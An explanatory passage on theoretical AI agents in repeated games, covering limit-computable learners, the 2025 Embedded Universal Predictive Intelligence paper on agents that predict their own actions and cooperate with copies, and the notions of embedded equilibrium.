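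The paper corrects a 2016 conference version by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, which had not fully proved the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The strategies are "limit-computable", meaning an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although it cannot tell when it has done so. Unlike AIXI, these learners can include agents as capable as themselves among their hypotheses.

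These agents can therefore learn to predict an exact copy very accurately. In the version for known games, however, each player starts with separate beliefs about the others' strategies and treats its own strategy as known, so its choice gives it no information about what the copy will do in the same round. It learns to play the equilibria of independent players.

### Predicting one's own actions

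*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation. An AIXI agent's hypotheses are environments that take its actions as input. In the paper, each hypothesis is a whole universe that produces both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent has to predict its own actions, and it uses the same model to predict other agents.

Beliefs about the agent and beliefs about other players can now affect each other. If the agent thinks that another player resembles it, its own cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues' agents use this evidence as evidential decision theory (EDT) does. An agent that recognises its exact copy expects a payoff of 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. It doesn't need a proof that the programs match or access to the other player's code. Partial resemblance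 can also count as evidence.

The paper argues that an agent does not need a special assumption to expect resemblances between itself and its environment. Its ideal agent, like AIXI, gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two unrelated programs of that size needs about 2,000 bits for them, but a universe with two copies needs little more than 1,000 because the description can reuse the same text. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under a prior of this kind, the agent's policy and its environment always share some information.

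These agents face the grain-of-truth problem too, because the universes they consider contain other agents of the same kind. To solve it, Meulemans and colleagues introduce the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can reason consistently about universes in which other agents use the same predictor. They prove that it exists and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles. Like AIXI, it is an ideal to compare real systems with.

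They also define two alternatives to the Nash equilibrium. In an "embedded equilibrium", each player's policy is best given how similar the players really are. In a "subjective embedded equilibrium", it is best given what the player believes about itself, the others and the similarities between them. The main theorem is that agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth approach a subjective embedded equilibrium. They approach an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions.

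The agents' predictions become accurate for what actually happens, but not necessarily for actions they never take. Suppose two copies start out believing they are unrelated, and both defect in every round. Each can learn to predict perfectly that both will defect and still expect to get 0 if it cooperates. Given these beliefs, defecting is best, and nothing that happens in the game corrects them. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that exact copies will cooperate, although agents that begin with a strong enough belief in their similarity will.

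Trying out cooperation at random may not correct the mistake either. Demski and Garrabrant warn that an action taken unpredictably can have a different result from the same action taken habitually. In their example, someone applying to be a security guard is interviewed by an excellent judge of character, who may fail to foresee a single random theft but would never hire a habitual thief. Two copies that normally defect have a similar problem if they experiment independently, because when one tries cooperating, the other almost always defects.
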